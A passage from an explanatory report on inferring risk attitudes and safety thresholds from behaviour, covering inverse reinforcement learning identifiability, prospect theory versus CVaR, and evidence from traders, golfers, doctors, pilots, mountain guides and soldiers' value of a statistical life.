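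This problem is provably general. Two utility functions can fit a person's behaviour perfectly in one environment yet share no optimal policy in another with different probabilities or rewards. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal for one function can be much worse for the other. An analyst who picks a utility function only because it fits the data may therefore fail to predict or imitate the person well.

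Three of the 15 participants gave answers that fit risk aversion, risk neutrality and risk seeking almost equally well. Lazzati and Metelli calculated how far each participant's policy fell short of the best achievable expected utility, assuming in turn a square-root, linear or squared utility function. For these three participants, the shortfall was only about 1% under every function.

Observing choices in more environments helps to identify U. In the €50 example, an analyst could raise the chance of winning until the person switches to the gamble. If the switch comes at 58%, U(50) is 58% of U(150), and repeating the procedure with other amounts would trace out the whole curve. Lazzati and Metelli proved that the optimal policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards identify U uniquely. No real dataset comes close to covering every such set, and the proof also assumes that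 the person maximises the expected utility of a known reward in every environment.

### Preferences or irrationality

Without further assumptions, even unlimited data on an expert's choices would not determine their risk attitude. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

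Preferring the simplest explanation of an expert's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Such a program needs little extra code to generate the behaviour too, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Some absurd explanations come close to that minimum. For example, a pilot might want nothing and follow a fixed list of actions, or might be perfectly rational and want only to perform the actions on the list. Each explanation needs just the list and a few more lines of code.

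Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. A pilot who wants to get home safely and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to crash but plans so badly that they keep getting home. The second pilot has both the reward and the planner reversed, and the program that describes this pilot is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of each bias in each situation and depends on judgements about rationality that differ between cultures and even within one person. The result about opposite rewards doesn't rely on this conjecture, but it does assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, and computer scientists have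 no agreed way to rule such languages out.

Progress is still possible despite this argument. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and suggest building a small set of these into the algorithms. Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision, since different reasoning can lead to the same action. In their example, a poker player calls a bet either because she wants to win money and has worked out the odds from her cards, or because she wants her opponent to win and has read his confidence as a sign of a strong hand.

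A third option is to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann thought an early attempt looked promising. But Chan and colleagues report that when Rohin Shah and others tried this approach in 2019, it improved very little on assuming noisy rationality. Shah's team blamed the brittleness of their deep-learning model.

For safety thresholds, the most extreme cases are easy to exclude because hardly anyone would object to assuming that pilots want to survive. But that assumption doesn't help an analyst choose between the fearful pilot and the risk-averse one. Both are sensible, and neither explanation is obviously simpler.

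### When the model is slightly wrong

An analyst who assumes a particular planner will get it at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out how large an error this can cause in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every policy in the same order.

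For a broad class of models, including the usual model of a noisily rational person, they proved that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can push the distance close to 1. This can happen when preferences are faint, because someone who slightly likes an outcome and someone who slightly dislikes it both act almost at random, so a tiny change in the data can make one look like the other. Small errors in the assumed discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which point the two rewards have almost nothing in common. A wrong assumption about how noisy the person is does not cause this kind of error.

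These are worst cases, and errors can be much smaller in simple problems. If an analyst uses expected value and takes the pilot's threshold to be 1 in 900 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the inferred size of the disaster is 899 instead of 999, an error of only 10%. The error is small because the analyst has fixed all but one number in the reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still one of the options. With pilots, the greater worry is a large mistake, such as failing to notice that the pessimistic pilot exaggerates the danger tenfold.

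An analyst can also be wrong about the person's options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier research showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inference. For example, a pilot may fly on into cloud because the airport behind has closed and there is no safe alternative. An analyst who thinks the pilot could have turned back would wrongly infer that the pilot was reckless.

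### Biases can be informative

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes making the model of the person more accurate by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Replacing expected value with cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is an example of adding detail by hand. Chan and colleagues found that getting the details right can prevent errors and also let us learn more about a biased person's preferences than about a rational person's.

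In one driving simulation, a car that planned far ahead behaved in much the same way whatever its preferred speed, so the algorithm learned almost nothing from watching it about which of four possible rewards was the true one. A short-sighted car left the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged into traffic. An observer who knew that the car was short-sighted could therefore infer something about its preferences.

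Chan and colleagues also ran exact inference in 20 small, randomly generated environments. Every kind of bias they tested, except one modelled on prospect theory, had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than with a rational agent. The prospect theory model included loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity but no probability weighting, so the result may not apply to full CPT. Still, it gives no reason to expect more accurate inference from an expert who follows prospect theory than from a rational one.

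The benefit requires an accurate model of the agent. When the algorithm treated biased agents as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noisy rationality. This is encouraging for anyone who has only average values of the CPT parameters, but all the agents were simulated and had one bias each.

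### Teaching a robot the wrong lesson

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (July 2026), Tung, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a learner makes wrong assumptions about its teacher's risk attitude. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. A synthetic teacher compared pairs of robot actions, each with a range of possible outcomes, and the learner used the comparisons to infer how much the teacher cared about things like collisions, progress and keeping a distance.

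Tung and colleagues tested two kinds of learner on teachers who followed either expected utility or cumulative prospect theory (CPT). One kind assumed expected utility with linear utility, and the other assumed CPT and estimated its parameters together with the reward. They scored the learners by regret, the value lost when the learner's choice of action replaced the teacher's in new scenes. With CPT teachers, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the other learner's stayed higher. With expected-utility teachers, the simpler learner did best, because the extra CPT parameters made learning less efficient.

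Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner explained the CPT teacher's caution by distorting the reward. That is plausible, since an analyst who assumes that a CPT pilot maximizes expected value makes a similar error, inferring from the pilot's threshold a disaster of size 999 instead of 88. But Tung and colleagues measured only regret, not how far the inferred reward was from the true one. Low regret also doesn't show that the CPT learner separated the reward from the risk attitude, because errors in the two could have cancelled out.

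The dangers were also fairly common, since each action had 50 simulated outcomes and none had a probability below 2%. The simulation shows that assuming the wrong theory can lead to worse results when the teacher follows one of two known theories. Tung and colleagues leave a test with people to future work.

### What can narrow the possibilities

Varying the tasks is the most direct remedy, because each new combination of benefit, disaster and probability can rule out some explanations. But this requires many decisions under well-documented conditions, and it assumes that the expert has the same risk attitude in all of them. That assumption is doubtful, given how differently people treated lotteries and equivalent pointing tasks. Some explanations also predict the same choices however much the benefit and the disaster vary, as the example of the pessimistic and risk-averse pilots shows.

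Measuring beliefs separately could tell those two pilots apart. The analyst could ask each pilot before take-off how likely a disaster is, but few people can give a reliable figure for a danger of 1 in 1,000, and a pilot might exaggerate the danger to justify turning back. The analyst could instead offer a bet on a harmless event. Suppose the records give a 1% chance that a storm will close the destination, and the pilot would receive $20 if it does and pay $1 if it doesn't. A pilot who thinks the chance is 10% expects to gain $1.10 and accepts, while one who believes the records and minimises CVaR with α = 0.1 refuses.

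The bet works because the storm now brings a gain, so exaggerating its probability makes the pilot bolder. It fails with someone who expects the worst in every situation, because they would also expect to lose the bet. Chan and colleagues model this pessimism by raising the probability of bad outcomes exponentially with how bad they are. In entropic risk, the same distortion represents a risk attitude, so whether it counts as a mistaken belief or a risk attitude depends partly on which theory the analyst chooses.

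Researchers have to measure skill separately, which takes many trials when disasters are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a pilot's chance of crashing in certain weather is below 1 in 1,000, an operator would need about 3,000 simulated flights without a crash. Telling people the exact probabilities, as Lazzati and Metelli did, removes most of the uncertainty about beliefs and skill, but only in tasks where someone knows the probabilities.

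Analysts can also design choices to reveal a risk attitude, including with algorithms that pick the next question, but the answers are hard to apply to real work. Lazzati and Metelli asked each participant what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as various sure amounts, and built that person's utility function from the answers. On average, participants' choices in the five-move game fell 22% short of the optimum under their own measured utility, compared with 28% under linear utility and 13% under square-root utility. Using the same square-root curve for everyone fitted better than the personal measurements for 12 of the 15 people. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people struggle to apply their attitude to a single gamble across a sequence of decisions, and that the square-root curve may suit this game but work less well elsewhere.

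When these measurements are unavailable or inconclusive, the analyst can report every threshold that fits the evidence. Similarly, one of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms checks whether a proposed utility function is compatible with the observed behaviour, within a set tolerance, rather than choosing a single function. An analyst could apply the same test to combinations of feared loss, belief, skill and risk attitude, and calculate the threshold implied by each combination that passes. The resulting range covers only the explanations the analyst thought to include, and it may be too wide to settle a decision.

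An operator can still use the range to see what it most needs to find out. Suppose its pilots must be like one of the three in the table. If the operator wants to keep their risk attitude and correct only their beliefs, it faces a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it learned that the pilots believe the records, it could set the limit at 1 in 1,000. A risk-neutral operator faces the same range, but that finding wouldn't narrow it, because the operator would still need to know whether the pilots regard a crash as 999 or 99 times as bad as getting home is good.

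## Whether professionals follow prospect theory

The standard parameters of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) come from 25 students. An analyst who applies them to a surgeon or a trader assumes that years of practice change little. Practice could weaken loss aversion or teach people to weight probabilities more accurately. It could also change only the reference point, so that an outcome a novice counts as a loss seems normal to an expert.

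These changes can have similar effects on behavior. For the pilot who stops at a danger of 1 in 1,000, losing all loss aversion would raise the threshold to 1 in 314, and starting to expect to get home every night would raise it to 1 in 297. It would be hard to tell from a flight log which change had occurred. The difference would matter to an operator because planning for a diversion would restore caution only if the reference point had moved.

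Researchers have studied whether professionals follow prospect theory by looking at traders, golfers and doctors, who risk money, a tournament or a patient's health at work, but not their own lives.

### Dealers in collectibles

People often want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Prospect theory attributes this to loss aversion, since giving up something you own is a loss. In 2003, the economist John List published a test of the effect from a sports-card show. He gave each of 148 people one of two pieces of sports memorabilia and offered to swap it for the other. Because he assigned the pieces at random, about half the people should have wanted to swap. Only 23% of ordinary visitors swapped, compared with 45% of dealers. Visitors who traded at least six times a month swapped about as often as the dealers, while only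 7% of the less active visitors did.

In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, List (2004) analysed data from more than 375 people in a working market. Prospect theory described inexperienced consumers well, whereas people with intense market experience behaved largely as standard economic theory predicts. According to List, experience mainly changed how people sold, making them more willing to part with what they owned.

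This is good evidence that experience can remove the endowment effect, but dealers may still be loss averse about things they mean to keep. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point is what a person expects, so a dealer who expects to sell a card does not feel selling it as a loss. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, conjecture that the effect comes mainly from uncertainty about the trade itself, rather than uncertainty about which of two goods to choose. If they are right, dealers may swap freely because trading is familiar to them. It is also possible that people who hate parting with things rarely become dealers.

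None of these swaps involved stated odds or a rare disaster. Even if the dealers were no longer loss averse at all, the results would not show how they weight a 1 in 1,000 chance.

### Traders and frequent bad news

An investor who checks share prices every day sees more losses than one who checks once a year. If losses hurt more than gains please, the daily checker will find shares less attractive. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used this combination of loss aversion and frequent checking, called myopic loss aversion, to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds.

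Haigh and List (2002) suspected that professionals would be largely free of myopic loss aversion. For *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, they recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, and 64 undergraduates for comparison. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units and chose how many to bet. Each bet had a one in three chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Otherwise, the participant lost the stake. Some participants bet round by round. Others set a single bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. Each unit was worth 4 cents to a trader and 1 cent to a student, and the median trader earned about $40 in 25 minutes.

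| | Average bet, round by round | Average bet, three rounds at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45 | 75 |
| Students | 51 | 62.5 |

The effect was more than twice as large among the traders. It persisted when participants bet their winnings in three further rounds. Traders risked about 60% of their money when they bet on the three rounds as a block, and less than 40% when they bet round by round. The trader group included clerks and exchange staff, but Haigh and List found no significant difference between them and the people who traded for a living.

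Loss aversion produces this pattern only within a narrow range of λ. If value is linear on each side of zero, one bet is attractive when λ is below 1.25. Three bets together lose money only if all three fail, so they are attractive when λ is below 1.56. Someone with a λ between 1.25 and 1.56 would bet in blocks but refuse to bet round by round. Someone with the standard 1992 estimate of 2.25 would refuse both, so the result fits much milder loss aversion than that estimate.

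Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can also produce this pattern. Someone who minimises the CVaR of the next result they will see would accept the block and refuse the single bet if α were between about 91% and 93%. Entropic risk can't explain the difference, because the entropic risks of independent bets add up. The experiment therefore shows that traders judge results a few at a time and dislike losses in some form, but not that they use a reference point.

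*Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Larson, List and Metcalfe, 2016) tested currency traders who did not know they were in an experiment. The traders, most of whom worked for hedge funds, investment banks and trading firms, signed up to try a new trading platform for two weeks. Each started with £1 million of play money, which they could put into a fund that followed the US dollar. Every £500 of profit earned them £1 of real trading credit. The average trader earned £1,010, more than a third of two weeks' pay. One randomly chosen group saw prices every second, and the other every four hours.

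About 150 traders logged in and made at least one trade. Over the last fifth of the experiment, those who saw prices every four hours kept 36.4% of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 27.4% for those who saw them every second. The four-hour group also made 53% more profit. Years of market experience made no significant difference to the effect.

The realism makes this a stronger test than the betting game, but the traders' beliefs about the fund could explain some of the result. They had to learn how good the fund was from its prices, and the gap between the groups opened mainly in the last three days. A trader who repeatedly saw the price fall may have formed a lower opinion of the fund. Traders also couldn't lose their own money, because those who finished below £1 million just earned no credit. An exceptional week also pushed the fund's average return to 236%, which Larson and colleagues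 give as a reason for caution.

Records of ordinary trading also point towards loss aversion. A research digest from the CFA Institute (2005), a professional body for investment analysts, describes a study of 426 people who traded Treasury-bond futures on their own accounts at the Chicago exchange in 1998. The researchers compared the risks each trader took in the afternoon with their profit or loss that morning. After a profitable morning, a trader who became overconfident would take more risk, while a loss-averse trader would take less. The CFA Institute reports that the traders were "highly loss-averse". Their reference point seems to have been close to their balance at the start of the day, even though one morning's result makes little difference to a trader's lifetime wealth.

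### Professional golfers

Most professional golf tournaments count only total strokes over 72 holes. But each hole has a par, the number of strokes a professional often needs. Making a putt saves one stroke whether it is for par or for a birdie, which is one stroke better than par. If par is the reference point, though, missing a par putt is a loss, while missing a birdie putt only gives up a gain.

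Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, analysed more than 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers at 239 tournaments between 2004 and 2009. The stakes were high, with an average purse of about $5 million per tournament in 2008. Lasers had recorded where the ball stopped to within an inch, which made it possible to compare putts from within an inch of each other on the same hole in the same tournament. Golfers made birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than comparable par putts, and Pope and Schweitzer concluded that neither ball position nor knowledge gained from an earlier putt explained the difference.

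In their model, a golfer concentrates harder until a little more effort is no longer worth it. Loss aversion makes the benefit of holing a par putt λ times as large, so the golfer tries harder. The gap of 2 percentage points doesn't give a value for λ, because nobody knows how much a putt improves with extra effort.

The golfers also took less risk on birdie putts. Their missed birdie putts were softer than their missed par putts and more often stopped short of the hole. A soft putt makes the next one easier but is less likely to go in. CVaR applied to the total score can't easily explain any of this, because counting strokes from par only adds a constant to every outcome. This is the clearest sign of a reference point in studies of professionals.

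The reference point also seems to change. The accuracy gap was largest in the first round and less than half as large in the fourth, when a golfer may care more about rivals' scores than about par. Pope and Schweitzer also looked at holes where professionals expect to score above or below par, and the results were consistent with Kőszegi and Rabin's theory.

A golfer's earlier scores can also affect performance directly. In the first round, golfers over par for the day take more risks, as prospect theory predicts. In the third round, those over par for the tournament show a "cold hand", where poor play tends to follow poor play. The two effects are hard to separate, since a golfer who takes more risks after a bad start may score worse as a result.

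### Measuring loss aversion and probability weighting

Researchers have also estimated prospect theory's functions directly from professionals' choices. A thesis on portfolio managers, *Parameter-free measurement of the utility function and loss aversion under prospect theory* (2007), used a method that doesn't assume a particular formula for the value function. The managers' value functions were concave for gains and convex for losses, as in laboratory studies. They were loss averse, but the median manager was less so than the median student.

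Private bankers and fund managers are also risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, and they are less loss averse than most people in laboratory studies. But a substantial minority concentrate on gains and largely ignore losses.

Weaker loss aversion raises the crash risk at which a pilot turns back, and a pilot who ignored losses altogether would never turn back. If λ were 1.5 instead of 2.25, and the pilot viewed a crash the same way, the threshold would be about 1 in 560 instead of 1 in 1,000.

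Professionals may be less loss averse because the more loss-averse people are less likely to stay in the job. *Loss Aversion Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors* uses surveys to measure the loss aversion of mutual fund managers. The more loss-averse managers took less downside risk, earned lower risk-adjusted returns and were more likely to lose their contracts. If employers keep dismissing the most loss-averse managers, those who remain will be less loss averse on average, even if experience has changed nobody's attitude. Researchers can't separate this selection from the effect of experience by comparing veterans with students. They would have to follow the same people through their careers.

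Probability weighting may disappear among people who work with odds every day. In 1996, Craig Fox, Brett Rogers and Amos Tversky asked professional options traders to price gambles with stated probabilities, and the traders' prices matched the expected values. When the payoffs depended on future share prices, the traders violated expected utility in the way that prospect theory predicts. Fox and colleagues attributed this to the traders' judgements of how likely the events were. An operator can more easily justify correcting a misjudged probability than overriding an expert's considered wish to give bad outcomes extra weight.

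### Doctors and their patients

Wording seems to affect doctors' choices despite their medical training. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians, patients and business students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave a better chance of being alive after five years, but 10% of patients died during or soon after the operation, whereas nobody died during radiation treatment. When the researchers gave the figures as chances of survival, 84% of the physicians chose surgery, but only 50% did when the same figures were given as chances of death. The change in wording affected the physicians at least as much as the patients.

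As with Kahneman and Tversky's imaginary bonuses, no risk measure applied to the final outcomes can explain that change. The choice was hypothetical, so it doesn't show that a doctor with a real patient would be as easily swayed. But a hospital that asks its surgeons for a safety threshold may get a different one depending on whether it asks for the highest death rate they would accept or the lowest survival rate.

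Doctors may also accept different risks for themselves and for patients. In 2011, Peter Ubel and colleagues gave 242 US physicians a choice between two operations for colon cancer. One had a higher death rate, while the other left some survivors with lasting complications. Of the physicians choosing for themselves, 38% chose the operation with the higher death rate, but 25% of those advising a patient recommended it. In an influenza treatment scenario given to 698 physicians, 63% chose the option with the higher death rate for themselves and 49% recommended it to a patient.

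An analyst would infer a lower threshold from the doctors' advice than from their choices of treatment for themselves, though their risk attitudes may be the same in both cases. Doctors may mind complications less when someone else has to live with them, which makes b, the benefit of avoiding complications, smaller. They may also feel more responsible for a death that follows their advice, which makes L larger. Either explanation would make doctors more cautious about death when advising, and the responses don't show which is right.

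### Rare events learned from experience

The standard weighting function comes from studies in which people read the probabilities. Professionals learn many probabilities on the job, which can reverse the usual tendency to overweight rare outcomes. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. Half read the odds, and the other half pressed buttons to draw random outcomes from each gamble as often as they liked before choosing. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Among the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, as if buying insurance, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

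Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. Sampling error explains part of it. The typical student drew about 15 outcomes, seven or eight from each gamble. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In 2018, Dirk Wulff and colleagues analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the main cause of the gap. But the gap remained when sampling error was close to zero. They also found signs that, in choices between a safe option and a risky one, people weight probabilities differently after learning them from experience.

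Professionals have far more experience than a student pressing a button, but disasters at work are also far rarer. A surgeon who has done 700 operations, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, would expect to have seen 0.7 deaths, which is also the number of losses a student would expect from seven draws with a 10% chance of loss. The surgeon has a 50% chance of having seen none. A record of 700 operations without a death is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as about 1 in 230, so it does not show that the risk is zero.

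This sampling error can mislead an analyst as well as the surgeon. Suppose every surgeon will accept a risk of death of at most 1 in 1,000, and the true risk of an operation is 1 in 500. If each has done 500 of these operations and relies only on personal experience, about 37% will have seen no deaths and will carry on. An analyst who knows the true risk will conclude that these surgeons accept a risk of at least 1 in 500. Their real limit is half that, and they would stop if they saw the hospital's combined figures.

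Weighting is a separate matter. Suppose a surgeon knows the true risk and has the same parameters as the pilot, with a λ of 2.25 and a disaster 88 times as large as the benefit. The table shows the effect of changing only the weight on a rare disaster. The last row is illustrative, not measured.

| Weight on a rare disaster | Threshold if L is 88 | L inferred from a threshold of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
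| 1992 function | 1 in 1,000 | 88 |
| Equal to its probability | 1 in 117 | 1,020 |
| Half its probability | 1 in 59 | 2,240 |

A surgeon who weights a disaster at half its actual probability, but fears it just as much, accepts 17 times the risk that the 1992 function predicts. If a surgeon with that weighting still accepts a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000, they must regard the disaster as about 25 times worse than the standard parameters suggest.

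The correction Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed would then have to run in the opposite direction. For an expert who gives rare disasters half their due weight, removing the probability weighting tightens the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. An operator who assumed the textbook pattern would instead loosen it to 1 in 117, which is 17 times too loose for such an expert.

Hertwig's participants were students, and surgeons learn about risks from journals and colleagues' cases as well as from their own operations, so it isn't safe to assume either function for them. Giving a surgeon the true figure removes the sampling error, but it also turns an experienced risk into a described one, which the surgeon may overweight. A hospital could measure the difference by giving the same surgeons the same decision twice, once with a printed risk and once after many simulated operations at that risk.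 The simulator would have to produce deaths at exactly the printed rate to keep sampling error out of the comparison.

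## Risk attitudes of people who work in danger

Pilots, mountain guides, soldiers and fishers risk their lives at work, unlike traders and golfers. An experiment cannot ethically expose them to a real chance of death, so researchers rely on questionnaires, simulators, records of past decisions and the extra pay people accept for dangerous work.

### Pilots

Prospect theory predicts that a pilot who sees turning back as a loss will take a bigger risk to avoid it. In 1995, O'Hare and Smitheram tested this with pilots on a simulated cross-country flight into worsening weather. Pilots who considered the decision in terms of losses were more likely to continue than those who considered it in terms of gains. The possible outcomes were the same, so CVaR and entropic risk predict no difference. But pilots can't die in a simulator, so they may worry more about losing time than they would on a real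 flight.

A later simulator experiment, by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare in 2002, suggests that beliefs matter too. Some pilots met bad weather early in a flight and others met it late. Those who met it early flew further into it and judged the conditions more optimistically. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pilots pressed on because they hated to waste the distance already covered. The result doesn't rule out that pilots treat getting home as their reference point, which could affect them as much at the start of a trip as near the end.

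Hunter tried to measure beliefs and risk tolerance separately. He asked visitors to a Federal Aviation Administration website to rate the danger of 43 situations, most of them in the air, and then play three games that involved taking risks. About 400 pilots finished. They also reported how often they had met hazards such as low fuel or unexpected cloud in the previous two years. Pilots who gave the weather situations lower danger ratings reported more hazards (correlation −0.20). Game scores were almost uncorrelated with hazards, and Hunter concluded that pilots get into trouble by misjudging risk rather than tolerating it.

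The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlation fell to −0.12 once Hunter controlled for flying time and how dangerous pilots found everyday activities. The hazard score also counted every time a pilot turned back or diverted because of weather, which 57% had done at least once. A cautious pilot who often turns back would get a high score, which could hide a real link between risk tolerance and danger.

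Such a score reveals little about the model behind a player's choices, as one of the games shows. Players chose aircraft one at a time from a set of ten, one of which was supposedly defective. Each safe flight earned points, but a player who chose the defective aircraft lost all the points from that round. Hunter did not fit a model to the choices. The table shows when each model predicts a player will stop if every flight earns one point.

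| Model | Flights before stopping |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 |
| CVaR of the round's score, α = 50% | 2 or 3 |
| CPT, reference point at zero points | 6 |
| CPT, reference point at the points earned so far | 2 |

In the last two rounds, pilots stopped after an average of 4.8 flights. This average is close to the expected-value prediction, but a mixture of CPT players with different reference points could produce it too. The prizes may also have encouraged risk-taking, because only pilots with a total score in the top 10% could enter the draw for a satellite navigation receiver.

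Knecht and Frazier (2015), in *Pilots' Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance Using Graphical Risk-Proxy Gradients*, used a three-page paper test based on weather radar maps. They defined risk as the chance of significant damage to the aircraft and counted fuel cost as part of the motivation for taking the risk. This comes closer to stating L and b, although damage to an aircraft is much less severe than a fatal crash.

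### Mountain guides

Helicopter skiing companies keep daily records of what their guides consider safe enough. At Northern Escape Heli Skiing in British Columbia, the guides meet each morning and code each run as open or closed. Sterchi, Haegeli and Mair (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between avalanche hazard and run list terrain choices*, analysed 26,488 of these codes from six winters. As the guides' own hazard rating rose from the lowest level to the highest, the odds that a steep alpine run was open fell by a factor of more than 1,000. For one class of gentler runs, many of them through trees, the odds fell by a factor of about 20. Some of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers had grouped the runs by how guides coded them in past winters.

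If guides had closed a run the day before but skied it within the past week, its odds of opening were 31 times as high as if they had not skied it that week. A run that otherwise had a 10% chance of opening would have a 78% chance. Guides know more about the snow on a run they have just skied, and skiing also packs the snow down and can make it more stable, so the higher odds need not mean that familiarity makes guides more tolerant of risk.

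Deep persistent slabs, weak layers far down in the snow that can last for months, led guides to close steep runs more often than the hazard rating alone would predict. Guides may dislike the uncertainty, which would be ambiguity aversion, or they may expect larger avalanches. Sterchi and colleagues statistically modelled when runs open, not guides' risk attitudes, so their results can't show which explanation is right or whether CPT fits better than CVaR.

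A run opens only if every guide agrees. If the guides' limits range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the list of open runs reflects the strictest limit, 1 in 10,000. An analyst who treated the list as a typical guide's choice would overestimate how cautious most of the team is.

Researchers also use satellite tracking to see where guides ski. Thumlert and Haegeli, in *Can We Derive an Avalanche Terrain Severity Rating from Observed Terrain Selection*, asked whether these choices could be used to measure terrain severity. The idea makes sense if guides keep the remaining risk roughly constant, skiing severe terrain only when the snow is stable. But an analyst can't use the same choices to measure both the danger and how much danger the guides accept. More recently, Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues (2025), in *Development of operational decision support tools for mechanized ski guiding*, combined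 terrain models, tracking data and machine learning to help guides choose terrain. A tool that learns from past choices will reproduce the guides' skill, their risk tolerance and any mistakes they share.

Guides also consider more than danger. *Quantitative examination of terrain perception and its effect on ski run choices* (2019), which surveyed guides at two companies, argues that research limited to avalanche-related terrain features gives an incomplete picture. At Northern Escape, some of the steeper runs also offer the best skiing. If b rises with p, guides who ski a dangerous run may be accepting the risk for unusually good skiing rather than showing a general taste for danger.

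### Soldiers and the value of a statistical life

Pay lets researchers put a number on the trade-off between danger and reward. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $600 a year more and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. For a worker who is indifferent between them, the rate of exchange is

$600 / 0.0001 = $6 million.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people accept for a small increase in their risk of death, or pay for a small reduction, divided by the change in risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each take a dangerous job that pays an extra $600 a year and adds 1 in 10,000 to their annual risk of death. Together they receive an extra $6 million a year and, on average, one more of them dies each year, so the VSL is $6 million. This does not mean that any of them agreed to die for $6 million. A worker who chooses the dangerous job shows only that their own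 VSL is at most $6 million, since they might have accepted less.

The US Army provides an unusually good record of such choices. In *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (2021), Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues studied 430,000 soldiers who decided whether to re-enlist between 2002 and 2010. The Army set bonuses centrally and changed them often, while death rates rose with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. For infantrymen, expected deaths over four years rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 per 1,000 in 2007.

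An extra $1,000 in bonus raised the chance of re-enlistment by 0.46 percentage points, and one more expected death per 1,000 soldiers lowered it by 0.26 points. Offsetting that added risk therefore takes a bonus of about $565 per soldier (0.26/0.46 × $1,000). Across 1,000 soldiers, that gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $565,000. Greenberg and colleagues' average estimates mostly fell between $500,000 and $900,000, around a tenth or less of typical estimates for American civilians.

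The estimated value of a statistical life (VSL) depends on how dangerous soldiers believed their jobs were. Greenberg and colleagues based the death rate on recent deaths in each occupation, and argue that soldiers were well informed about them. But if soldiers thought that only half of any increase in the death rate applied to them, their VSL would be about $1.13 million.

This estimate of the value of a statistical life (VSL) may not describe the rate at which any individual trades safety for money either. Suppose every soldier had a fixed limit on danger that no bonus could change, but the limits differed. A higher death rate would still drive away soldiers whose limits it exceeded, and a higher bonus would keep soldiers who would otherwise have left for reasons other than danger. The same calculation would produce a VSL even though no soldier had traded safety for money.

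### Why a VSL is not a limit

A VSL describes small changes near a person's current level of risk. Taken literally at every level, a VSL of $565,000 would mean that a soldier would accept certain death for that sum. Under expected utility, if u(w) is the utility of living with wealth w and u_D is the utility of death, the extra money needed per unit of extra risk is

VSL = [u(w) − u_D] / [(1 − p) · u′(w)],

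where u′(w) is the extra utility from one more dollar. The VSL therefore changes with wealth and with the risk the person already faces. It also gives no indication of where the person would refuse at any price. Suppose u_D is zero, and no amount of money could make life more than 25% better than it is now. That person would refuse any risk of death above 20%, because even unlimited money would leave them worse off on average. Someone else could have the same VSL today and no such limit.

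In the Army, the VSL rose steeply with danger. For men in combat jobs, it was $180,000 when the four-year risk of death was 1 per 1,000, $370,000 at 8 per 1,000 and $2.02 million at 24 per 1,000. The simple versions of the models used in this report's earlier calculations don't predict this increase.

Expected value and CVaR both imply a nearly constant VSL over this range if α is above 2.4%. With the 1992 weighting function, CPT implies that the VSL falls by about two-thirds, because an extra death per 1,000 adds much less weight when the risk is already high.

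Any of these models could still fit the estimates if the value of an extra dollar fell steeply enough. Linear interpolation between the three estimates gives total compensation of about $21,000 for going from 1 to 24 deaths per 1,000, which is less than a year's pay for these soldiers. An extra dollar would have to lose about 90% of its value over that range, and Rabin's argument makes such a drop implausible if utility depends on lifetime wealth. Soldiers may instead largely ignore death rates until the rates are high. Greenberg and colleagues compared several statistical models of the decision to re-enlist, but did not include CPT or CVaR.

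### Fishers

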